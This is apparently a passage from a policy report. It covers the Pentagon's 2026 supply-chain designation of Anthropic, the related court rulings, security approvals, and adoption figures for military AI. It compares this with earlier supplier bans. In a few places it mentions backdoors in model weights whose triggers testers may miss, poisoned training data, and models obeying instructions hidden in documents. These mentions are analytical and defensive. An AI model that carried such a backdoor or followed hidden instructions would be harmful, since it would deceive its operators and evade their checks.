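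Timing alone can't settle this, because in his statement of 26 February Amodei both refused the contract term and publicly criticized it. The memo is harder to reconcile with the majority's view, since Michael could have described the operational risk without mentioning the press. But in his ultimatum Hegseth demanded that Anthropic sign, not that it keep quiet, which supports the majority's view that the dispute was mainly about a contract.

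The legal tests and the actions under review also differed. In California, once Anthropic showed that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Judge Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which look more like punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own systems does. Henderson didn't rule on the speech question because she had found that the 2018 act did not authorise the exclusion.

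### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with the California ruling.

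On 20 November, when the court had not yet announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result. The court appears not to have announced a decision by early December, so the designation under the 2018 act remains in force.

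The government appealed in April against the temporary order in California, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against the final ruling as well.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

Supporters of the designation see the issue as one of democratic control. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor who can withhold, alter or restrict a critical technology creates an operational risk even without intending sabotage. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain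 Risk'*, welcomes the ruling as confirmation that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

This argument has force because a commander whose software will not carry out a lawful order faces much the same problem whether the cause is an enemy's backdoor or the developer's ethical limits. Disclosing those limits does not remove all the uncertainty, because two parties can read the same clause differently and may discover this only during an operation.

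The critics mostly accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, but they object to using a security law to do it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, although Congress's statements show that it had different threats in mind. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. CCIA's members have an obvious interest in limiting the power.

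CCIA had already joined TechNet and two other industry groups in supporting Anthropic in court. In California, the trade groups described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies that had to rebuild products because Claude had helped make them. Former military leaders, former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The OpenAI and Google employees wrote in a personal capacity, but their companies compete with Anthropic for the same work.

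Under ordinary purchasing rules, the Pentagon could have ended its own agreement with Anthropic, which had offered to help it do so. Contractors were harder to deal with because Claude was built into products such as Maven. Judge Lin thought existing rules on barred subcontractors could address that, and the Pentagon could also write a ban into each new contract. The 2018 act is quicker because one determination covers every contractor. MeriTalk reported in April that the label blocked companies from using Anthropic's models on their defence contracts.

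### From sabotage to supplier control

The D.C. Circuit's decision makes a supplier's control over its product a form of supply chain risk under the 2018 act. The majority found it enough that Anthropic could shape Claude in ways that might deny the Pentagon a function it wanted. The Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic planned to tamper with Claude, and nobody found that it had. But Judge Lin reads the 2011 law as requiring the Pentagon to have some reason to suspect covert sabotage.

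Suppose the developer of the imaginary image-analysis tool trains its model not to recommend a strike until a person has confirmed the target, and says so in the contract. Under Judge Lin's reading of the 2011 law, the developer has only set a condition of sale, and the Pentagon can accept it or not buy the product. But the same feature could justify excluding the developer from every Pentagon contract under the majority's reading of the 2018 act. Having disclosed the feature would not be a defence, though the secretary would still have to make the written findings and a court could still review them.

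The reasoning could apply to many companies, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests and release new versions that the buyer can't fully inspect. The majority's wording may not be limited to AI, since any software company that updates its product can change what the product does. The Pentagon is unlikely to designate a supplier it needs and gets on with, but critics worry that so much depends on the secretary's judgement of who is trustworthy.

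The ruling may also discourage candour. Anthropic stated its limits in a contract and defended them in public, and the government used both against it. Another developer might accept "all lawful uses", say nothing about what its model tends to refuse, and hope the question never comes up. The Pentagon would then learn about the refusal when an analyst ran into it. Such hidden behaviour is much closer to what Congress was worried about in 2011.

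## Security approval and the speed of adoption

Few AI vendors will face a designation like Anthropic's, but all must pass the Pentagon's routine security approvals. If fear of compromise delays commercial AI, it probably does so during these approvals, when officials decide whether to allow a product onto a military network.

### What each answer predicts

If fear of compromise slows adoption, we should see approvals take longer as officials add checks on suppliers, and some projects cancelled because nobody could vouch for a component. Total use should fall, or at least lag behind use in similar organisations. If fear mainly shifts orders to other vendors, total use should hold up while the mix of vendors changes. The analyst in the earlier example would keep working, using another company's image-analysis tool.

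Security checks can delay the adoption of AI even while its use grows quickly. Suppose a new check on suppliers delays every AI product by six months but leaves demand as strong as before. Use would still climb steeply once the products were approved, and a chart of it would show rapid growth and no sign of the delay. Rising totals can therefore refute the claim that security fears have stopped the Pentagon from adopting commercial AI, but they can't show that those fears have caused no delay. That would require records of how long each approval took and what the officials were checking.

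### The approvals a product needs

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can work with classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks who owns and controls the company, including foreign investors, and whether its senior managers can hold clearances. Anthropic got its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Developers can release several generations of AI models in that time, but the clearance belongs to the company, so Anthropic did not have to wait again for each new version of Claude.

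A cloud service that holds government data also needs authorisation under FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program), which lets agencies rely on a shared security review instead of each doing its own. The Pentagon adds a scale of impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified as secret. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude at FedRAMP High, the strictest grade, and at impact levels 4 and 5.

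By then, Pentagon staff had been using Claude Gov for three months through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, which presumably had their own approvals. Selling through an approved partner saves a newcomer a lot of time, but it can also let a component that nobody has examined closely reach a military network.

An authority to operate is narrower. The official who grants it formally accepts the remaining risk of running one system on one network, so a tool that the Army and the Navy run separately may need two authorities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that the White House budget office, in its guidance, tells agencies to obtain this authority before they deploy an AI system.

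Security approval also requires testing the model and the computers around it. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes how this works for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a computing environment separate from the commercial service, and the NSA looks for ways that attackers might get into it or the model might get out.

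ChatGPT is one of the few models on the portal for which both the announcement and launch dates are known. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June one of its officials expected a launch in early July, but the military version went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. xAI's Grok, which the Pentagon had signed up around December, launched the same day.

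A former defence official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". The work included finding enough computing power, tracking users and their security conditions, compiling data and anticipating what people would ask. Most of this would be necessary even if the Pentagon trusted OpenAI completely. The NSA does check security, but the official described its part as a search for weaknesses in the finished system, not an investigation of OpenAI's suppliers or training data.

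Approvals may have become faster, but the evidence comes from only two products, which went to different environments, and that is too little to establish a trend. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that one of them, GPT-4, took Microsoft 18 months to put on the government's secure cloud.

Each approval could catch some kinds of supply-chain compromise, but all four mainly address other risks.

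| Approval | What officials mainly check | Compromise it might catch | Compromise it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Ownership, foreign control, managers, protection of secrets | A front company or a hostile owner | Poisoned web pages, altered chips |
| Cloud authorisation | Access controls, encryption, monitoring, software updates | An intruder replacing the model file on the server | A backdoor already in the weights |
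| Authority to operate | Whether the remaining risk on one network is acceptable | A banned or known-bad component on the parts list | Anything that earlier reviewers failed to find |
| Model testing | Accuracy, resistance to attack | Crude poisoning that damages ordinary answers | A backdoor whose trigger the testers don't try |

Companies like those Mossad set up to sell pagers would struggle to get through 18 months of questions about their owners, but a reputable American developer whose model had learned a backdoor from the web could pass every step. The label on an approved product can also mislead people about this risk. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that approval at impact level 5 covers the environment and the information it may handle, and does not establish which model is more accurate or better suited to a task.

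Anthropic's case shows that these approvals are separate from a supply chain finding. The company had a clearance, cloud authorisations and a large agreement, and the court found that the Pentagon had identified no potential supply chain risk from it before 2 March 2026. A dispute over contract terms, rather than a failed security review, kept Claude off GenAI.mil.

### How much AI the Pentagon uses

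The best-known figure for the Pentagon's spending on AI is out of date. Banerjee and Aarne cite research showing that the potential value of its AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later, while the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. Potential value can be far higher than actual spending because it includes options the Pentagon may never use. The average potential value per contract rose from about $1.1 million to $6.5 million, which suggests that a few very large awards may account for much of the increase.

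The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies also had ceilings rather than fixed prices, at up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. GAO adds that Congress recently provided about $1.7 billion for AI across the government. These sums show that officials were willing to commit to commercial AI on a large scale, but they indicate little about how many people use it.

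GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal for office work, provides more direct evidence. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini approved at impact level 5, according to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. One Pentagon science official said a short-staffed team had used the portal to produce a report for Congress in about a week, and that the report was the team's best in five years (Fortune, 2026). By April, staff had used the portal to build 100,000 agents.

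Officials' figures for GenAI.mil's users are large but inconsistent. Emil Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using the portal, compared with 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Constantin (2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users, which is hard to believe given the figures that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave in September. Mazol said that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about 500,000 seemed to use it almost every day (Harper, 2026).

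A still larger number appeared a day or so later in the headline *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The portal can't have had 2 million users in a week if only 1.7 million people had ever used it, so the officials were presumably counting different things or using figures from different dates.

The most informative figure is the half million near-daily users, because logging in once out of curiosity is hardly adoption. They make up about 17% of the workforce and are roughly six times the total number of people who used generative AI before the portal opened. This makes it unlikely that fear has stopped adoption.

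It is harder to establish whether the Pentagon lags behind comparable organisations. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, far above the Pentagon's 17%. But the survey asked about any AI, while the Pentagon's figure counts only the heaviest users of one portal.

A bigger limitation is that the portal handles unclassified work, and OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use its models for combat. A backdoor in a program that drafts travel forms would worry the Pentagon much less than one in a program that finds missile launchers. Fear of compromise should slow adoption most on classified networks, where the fewest figures are public.

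At least one such tool, Maven, spread quickly. But in September Mazol still described spreading frontier models across the secret and top-secret networks as a future step. That later start could reflect fear of tampering, the extra work of protecting secrets, or a shortage of suitable computers.

### What officials blame for delay

Officials mostly attribute delays in buying AI to problems other than security. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four by the Pentagon, and interviewed officials there and at the Commerce Department. It grouped their complaints into six areas, none of which was supply-chain compromise: too few experts, unclear rights to data and intellectual property, slow contracting, vague requirements, difficult testing and unpredictable prices.

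The Pentagon's examples involve ordinary problems with cost, contracts and development. Licence fees for proposed software to improve targeting on a new Army combat vehicle would have been around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or over $500 million a year in total, and the Army rejected the proposal. Maven's early contracts lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. Staff on an Army project to build shared AI infrastructure said the traditional approach of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it did not suit AI. The sample also includes three tools that civilian agencies retired, and GAO does not attribute any of those decisions to distrust of a supplier.

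However, GAO's method could have missed a concern specific to the military. GAO started with problems that most of the five agencies had raised, then confirmed that all five shared them. Four of the five are civilian, so this process would have excluded a concern that only the Pentagon had. GAO also chose purchases that had reached a contract or agreement, so its sample would not include a tool that a security officer had rejected earlier.

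In 2024 the Pentagon's industrial-policy office asked the public what was holding back AI in the defence industry and received 48 submissions. Gaskins reports that respondents called overreliance on foreign suppliers "a key barrier", citing microelectronics and rare earth elements. This puts some of the blame on supply chains, but for foreign dependency rather than tampering. The office had also asked specifically about supply-chain resilience, so respondents were likely to mention it. They complained "overwhelmingly" about the complexity of government purchasing, and also mentioned scattered data and a shortage of trained staff.

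Other officials cite problems with management and hardware. In late 2024, the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* AI services and governance found that the office was overdue in producing both an AI policy and a plan to carry out the Pentagon's AI strategy. Cameron Stanley, who now heads the office, said at the conference Harper covered that the spread of AI "scares me, mainly because of capacity", meaning a shortage of computing power. He wants staff to choose models no larger than their tasks require. The Record notes that the hardware-style contracts General Caine criticised can also slow deployment.

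Supply-chain rules can cause delay. They held up the military GPS chip for more than two years, and the discovery of Chinese magnets disrupted the F-35 programme. Both cases involved physical parts in weapons or military equipment, for which the Pentagon had few or no alternatives. There seems to be no equally well-documented case of officials delaying a commercial AI model because they suspected tampering.

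No published study appears to isolate the delay that fear of compromise adds to the approval of military AI. A researcher would need to know when each vendor applied, what objections the reviewers raised and how long each one took to resolve. The researcher could then compare similar products that did and did not raise concerns about a supplier. The Pentagon may have begun to collect some of this information. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for monthly reports on how quickly its priority projects deploy AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The reports would help only if they also recorded the reasons for each delay.

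The evidence so far suggests that fear of tampering is a minor cause of delay for office software, well behind contracting, staffing and computing power. Its role in delaying classified tools is much less certain, because a reviewer's doubts about a supplier might themselves be classified.

### Faster approvals and the objections to them

The Pentagon's leaders have been trying to shorten approvals. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered that future contracts let the Pentagon deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing vendors. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, including those for testing, contracting and authorities to operate. Hegseth said the Pentagon now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according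 to an official account from Air University.

ChatGPT took almost seven times as long as the 30-day target. The comparison is a little unfair, since its first military version needed a new environment and a replacement model could use the existing one. But 30 days allows little time for the kind of checking ChatGPT went through, let alone for studying where a model's training data came from.

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Hegseth also wants offices to accept one another's authorities to operate more readily and quickly. This seems the most sensible of the changes. If the Army has already reviewed the imaginary image-analysis tool, a Navy official who reads the same documents will probably learn little more. The danger is that an altered software library that the Army's reviewers missed would reach the Navy too, without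 a second team checking for it. Offices could reduce that danger by sharing the paperwork but still running a few tests of their own.

Waiving tests is riskier, and the objections to the new pace mostly concern testing and oversight. In June 2026 GAO warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the Pentagon's independent test office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That warning covers weapons in general, not tampering specifically. The Pentagon also doesn't always apply the controls it already has. Advana, one of its data platforms, draws on 437 systems. The Pentagon's inspector general found several required safeguards missing from Advana's connections to those systems, MeriTalk reported. Better safeguards on those connections would protect more against an intruder who altered records than another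 review of the vendor's offices would.

Extra testing might not catch a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger, but it is still worth doing because it could reveal common faults, such as wrong answers or a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document.

The board also can't waive legal requirements. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper for programme managers, Courtney discusses the 30-day target alongside the binding requirements of the 2026 defence act. The board can waive tests that only Pentagon policy requires, but not the ban on DeepSeek or, from December 2027, the ban on chips from three Chinese companies. As a result, the Pentagon may remain strict about who made a product while examining the product itself less strictly. That would speed up approvals for acceptable vendors and continue to exclude the others, redirecting adoption more than slowing it.

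The White House has tried to move some of the checking earlier. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the NSA decide which advanced models are powerful enough for government review and creates a process for developers to submit them voluntarily before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A 30-day deadline would look much less reckless if the NSA had already studied the model for several weeks. But a developer can decline to take part, and the version the NSA reviews may differ from the one the developer later adapts for the military.

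## Where orders go when a supplier is barred

Four cases give an idea of who takes over when a government bars a supplier, what the change costs and whether total use falls: Chinese drones, telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, Claude, and NVIDIA's chips in China. In the Claude case, orders moved between American companies, so it can't be evidence of a shift from foreign to domestic supply, but it is the only case that involves a foundation model.

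### Chinese drones

In August 2017 the US Army told its units to stop using drones because of cyber vulnerabilities if they were made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the world market for small drones. In May 2018 the Pentagon suspended the use of all commercial off-the-shelf drones until it could deal with their security risks. The suspension applied wherever a drone was made, so the Marine Corps had to ground American quadcopters it had just begun issuing to infantry squads.

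Congress wrote a narrower ban into the defence authorisation act for 2020. Section 848 bars the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese drones, or any drone with certain Chinese parts, including flight controllers, radios, cameras and operating software. Later acts extended the ban to contractors and civilian agencies.

The Pentagon had few alternatives to DJI's drones. Ellen Lord, then its head of acquisition, complained in 2019 that DJI's cheap quadcopters had left the United States with hardly any small-drone industry. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, helped several companies adapt a reconnaissance drone they were developing for the Army. In August 2020, three years after the Army gave up DJI, the unit published a list of approved drones, called Blue UAS, from four American companies and one French company, Parrot.

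A 2021 Interior Department memo obtained by the Financial Times put the price of the approved drones at eight to 14 times what the department had paid before, and estimated that they would meet only about a fifth of its needs. Those needs, such as surveying land and watching wildfires, differ from the Army's, but American drones also did poorly in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that small American drones there were expensive, faulty and easy to jam. The head of Skydio, the best-known American maker, conceded that its own drone hadn't done well at the front, and Ukrainian units bought DJI drones instead.

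Orders have grown quickly since. In November 2025 the Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters that the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. The next month the Pentagon set out a programme of about $1 billion for small attack drones. Twelve companies were to supply 30,000 in the first phase at about $5,000 each, and five companies 150,000 in the last phase at about $2,300 each. The first competition took place in February 2026. The million drones and the programme's quantities are targets, not deliveries. The war in Ukraine prompted much of the demand, but the ban ensured that DJI would get none of the orders.

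American drones still depended on Chinese parts. Section 848 didn't list batteries or motors. When China imposed sanctions on Skydio in October 2024 for selling to Taiwan, the company lost its battery supplier. It rationed customers to one battery per drone and expected to wait until the following spring for new suppliers. Nobody had tampered with the batteries. Moving the order from DJI to Skydio had reduced the risk of a compromised radio or camera but left a foreign dependency among Skydio's own suppliers.

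### Huawei and ZTE

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 covers telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and some video and radio equipment from three other Chinese companies. From August 2019 it barred agencies from buying the equipment, and from August 2020 it barred them from contracting with any company that used it, even in work unrelated to the contract. A company that sold boots to the Pentagon therefore had to find out who made its office cameras. The government put the cost of the second part at more than $10 billion in its first year, far above the $1.86 billion it expects the ban on Chinese memory chips to cost over ten years.

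The Pentagon itself wasn't ready for the rule. Lord warned Congress in June 2020 that it could shut down parts of the defence industry because of equipment several tiers down the supply chain. The director of national intelligence gave the Pentagon a waiver for low-risk purchases such as food and clothing, then extended it to September 2022. In 2024, according to Bloomberg, the Pentagon was still asking for relief from the rule overseas, because Huawei was so entrenched in some countries where US forces operate that the department saw no alternative.

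The cost of replacing the equipment is clearest in a separate civilian programme for small American phone companies, many of them rural. Congress ordered the removal in March 2020 and provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved costs of $4.98 billion, so it could pay only about 40% of each claim. Some carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress didn't cover the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024, and crews were still taking equipment off towers in 2025.

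The orders went mostly to Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea, because no American company makes a full range of equipment for mobile networks. Service mostly continued, but the replacement ran years late and cost more than twice the original budget. Barring a supplier doesn't always help domestic companies, since there may be none that make the same equipment.

### Claude after March 2026

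When the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the company's models were the only ones on the Pentagon's classified systems, and US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The removal order of 6 March covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that a unit could apply to keep Claude for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative, if it submitted a plan to reduce the risk. Only Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, could approve an exemption.

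The deadline slipped twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but Davies's order allowed until 2 September. On 2 April Davies issued a nearly identical order that restarted the 180 days and moved the date to 29 September. The main difference between the two orders, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), was that the new one omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the government's actions a week before the new order, which probably explains the change.

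The order then had to be passed down the hierarchy and out to industry. The Air Force did not issue its own version, less than a page long, until 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. Some contractors had acted earlier. In April the drone maker General Atomics told its suppliers, in *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), to review their orders and be ready to confirm that they complied.

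Finding Claude was difficult for much the same reason as finding a Chinese memory chip. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it rents sends questions to Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that contractors may also struggle to show that their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic, and predicted "a flurry of waiver requests". The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many requests it has received or granted.

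On 1 May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced replacement deals with eight American companies to put their technology on secret and top-secret networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear how many already had authority to operate on those networks.

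Of the eight companies, OpenAI, xAI and Google were the obvious alternatives to Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here mainly for their data centres. NVIDIA and Reflection fit what Emil Michael described as a new effort to use open models, but Reflection had not publicly released a model. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth in July why the Pentagon had chosen the company (Warren (2026)).

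By 10 September, Michael said, most of the classified work had moved, with the rest due by the end of the month. The work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago". That is fast for the Pentagon, perhaps partly because Anthropic had already worked on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic's work there had "paved the way" for the others. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that it finished on time, or what the change cost.

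It is harder to establish whether the new models do the job as well. In February, sources doubted that Grok would be a like-for-like substitute for Claude, according to Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the dispute with Anthropic and had good reason to call the change a success, though the models had also improved in the meantime. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes of work there gets as much done as four hours on government systems. The complaint is mostly about the Pentagon's portal, which the official couldn't connect to an inbox or other software, so it would probably apply to any model on the portal.

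Replacing Claude didn't remove supplier control either. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after a public backlash. In her letter, Warren asked for the wording of all eight agreements, which the Pentagon had not released, and asked whether any company got terms that Anthropic was refused. Without the wording, outsiders can't tell how different the new vendors' terms are.

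### The exception for Mythos

One part of the Pentagon, the NSA, kept using Anthropic's technology. Two sources told Axios that the agency was using a new model, Mythos Preview, by April, and one of them said the model's use was spreading within the Pentagon (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 organisations because of its ability to attack computer systems. Most of those known to have it were using it to search their own networks for weaknesses.

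Civilian agencies also wanted Mythos. When some asked about it, the White House budget office said it was looking into the matter, and officials were negotiating terms with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two months later, agencies were still waiting for clear guidance, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026).

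Part of the NSA's reason was that Mythos could run on older chips. Current models from OpenAI and others needed NVIDIA's newest Grace Blackwell chips, and the intelligence agencies didn't have enough of them on classified networks. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* reports that the White House also approved a request to Congress for $9 billion for chips and data centres, and began redirecting $800 million from other budgets in the meantime.

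The exception had limits. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA lost access to a later version in June after the White House restricted it. But the exception is still awkward for the Pentagon's case. If officials truly feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, it is odd that they left one in use at the agency that spies on foreign governments. A more charitable reading is that they considered the risk real but smaller than the risk of going without the model. That is a reasonable judgement, but it also makes the exception a less intrusive measure of the kind Hegseth had said wasn't available.

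### NVIDIA's chips in China

China has a similar worry about American products. To comply with US export rules, NVIDIA designed a slower AI chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. Washington stopped sales in April 2025 but agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control the chip, not behaviour learned by a model. The regulator published no technical evidence but claimed that American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

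NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that building them in would be a gift to hackers. NVIDIA has a good reason to leave them out, since it would lose customers everywhere if someone found one, but that doesn't prove the chips are free of them. A Chinese laboratory that wanted proof would face the same problems inspecting a chip as the Pentagon does.

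The regulator also pointed to real proposals in Congress. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location, to catch smuggling into China. One method is to send the chip a message from a server at a known place and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. Congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but a chip can only seem closer if someone steals the key that signs its replies.

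Requiring a chip to report its location to an American company gives that company some control over the chip, though a location check doesn't let anyone switch it off. A later law could require more. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, occasionally inside the servers, to follow suspected smuggling. Beijing therefore had reasonable grounds to suspect American hardware in general, though none of this was evidence about the H20.

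Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work, and in September told large technology firms to stop ordering another NVIDIA chip made for China, according to the Financial Times. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Huawei and smaller Chinese designers stood to gain. The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese makers supplied about 41% of the AI accelerators sold in China in 2025.

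The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. It went back to NVIDIA's chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the finished model, and released the model late. Tencent spent less on equipment in 2025 than it had planned and blamed the supply of AI chips. The shortage slowed the growth of AI spending in China, but spending still rose.

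It is impossible to tell how much of this came from fear of backdoors, because American export controls were restricting the same chips. Pride may also have played a part. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip, to keep Chinese developers "addicted", and the Financial Times found that the remark had angered officials in Beijing. When Washington allowed sales of the much faster H200, Chinese customs at first kept it out. By late January 2026, according to Reuters, Beijing had approved imports of several hundred thousand for a few large companies, although any backdoor would presumably have been just as dangerous in the faster chip.

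### What made replacement easy or hard

| Case | Main replacements | Cost and delay | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese drones | American makers, plus one French | Three years to a first approved list; much higher prices | Stalled in 2018, later grew strongly |
| Huawei and ZTE | Swedish, Finnish and Korean makers | $4.98 billion for small carriers; over five years | Service mostly continued |
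| Claude | OpenAI and xAI | About seven months; no published cost | Grew |
| NVIDIA in China | Huawei and other Chinese makers | Weaker chips; at least one late model | Grew, but less than some companies planned |

The main difference is whether a comparable product was already on sale. OpenAI and xAI had models ready when the Pentagon turned against Claude, whereas American firms had to develop small drones almost from nothing. The work required to switch also matters. Engineers can point an application at a different model and spend some weeks rewriting and testing its instructions, but a crew has to climb a tower to replace a Huawei radio.

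Governments made exceptions where no substitute existed. The Pentagon wanted relief for Huawei networks abroad, the NSA kept using Mythos, and Beijing allowed imports of the H200. These exceptions make a long halt in military AI less likely than the severity of the bans suggests. The most valuable products may also get the least protection, because exceptions for them are the most tempting.

The four cases probably make the policy look better than it is, because all of them involve things a government wanted badly enough to replace. If a unit quietly gave up a small AI tool because it had doubts about the supplier, that would not make the news.

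### Microsoft's engineers in China

A domestic vendor can still have foreign staff. In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, at impact levels 4 and 5.

Pentagon rules require people who handle such data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft responded with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer in China would describe a fix, and an escort would enter the commands into the system. Many escorts earned little and knew far less about software than the engineers they supervised. One told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but "really can't tell".

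Under this arrangement, an engineer could have carried out an attack by slipping a harmful line into a routine repair, without having to break in, forge a brand or poison a web page. Microsoft said that its escorts were trained and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. No public evidence shows that anyone abused the access, but the arrangement would have made abuse hard to notice.

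Within days Microsoft said engineers in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud. In late August Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an outside audit of the escort programme and a separate Pentagon investigation into whether the engineers had harmed anything. ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft had given the Pentagon earlier that year mentioned escorts but not engineers in China. Congress banned the practice that December. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the results of the audit or the investigation.

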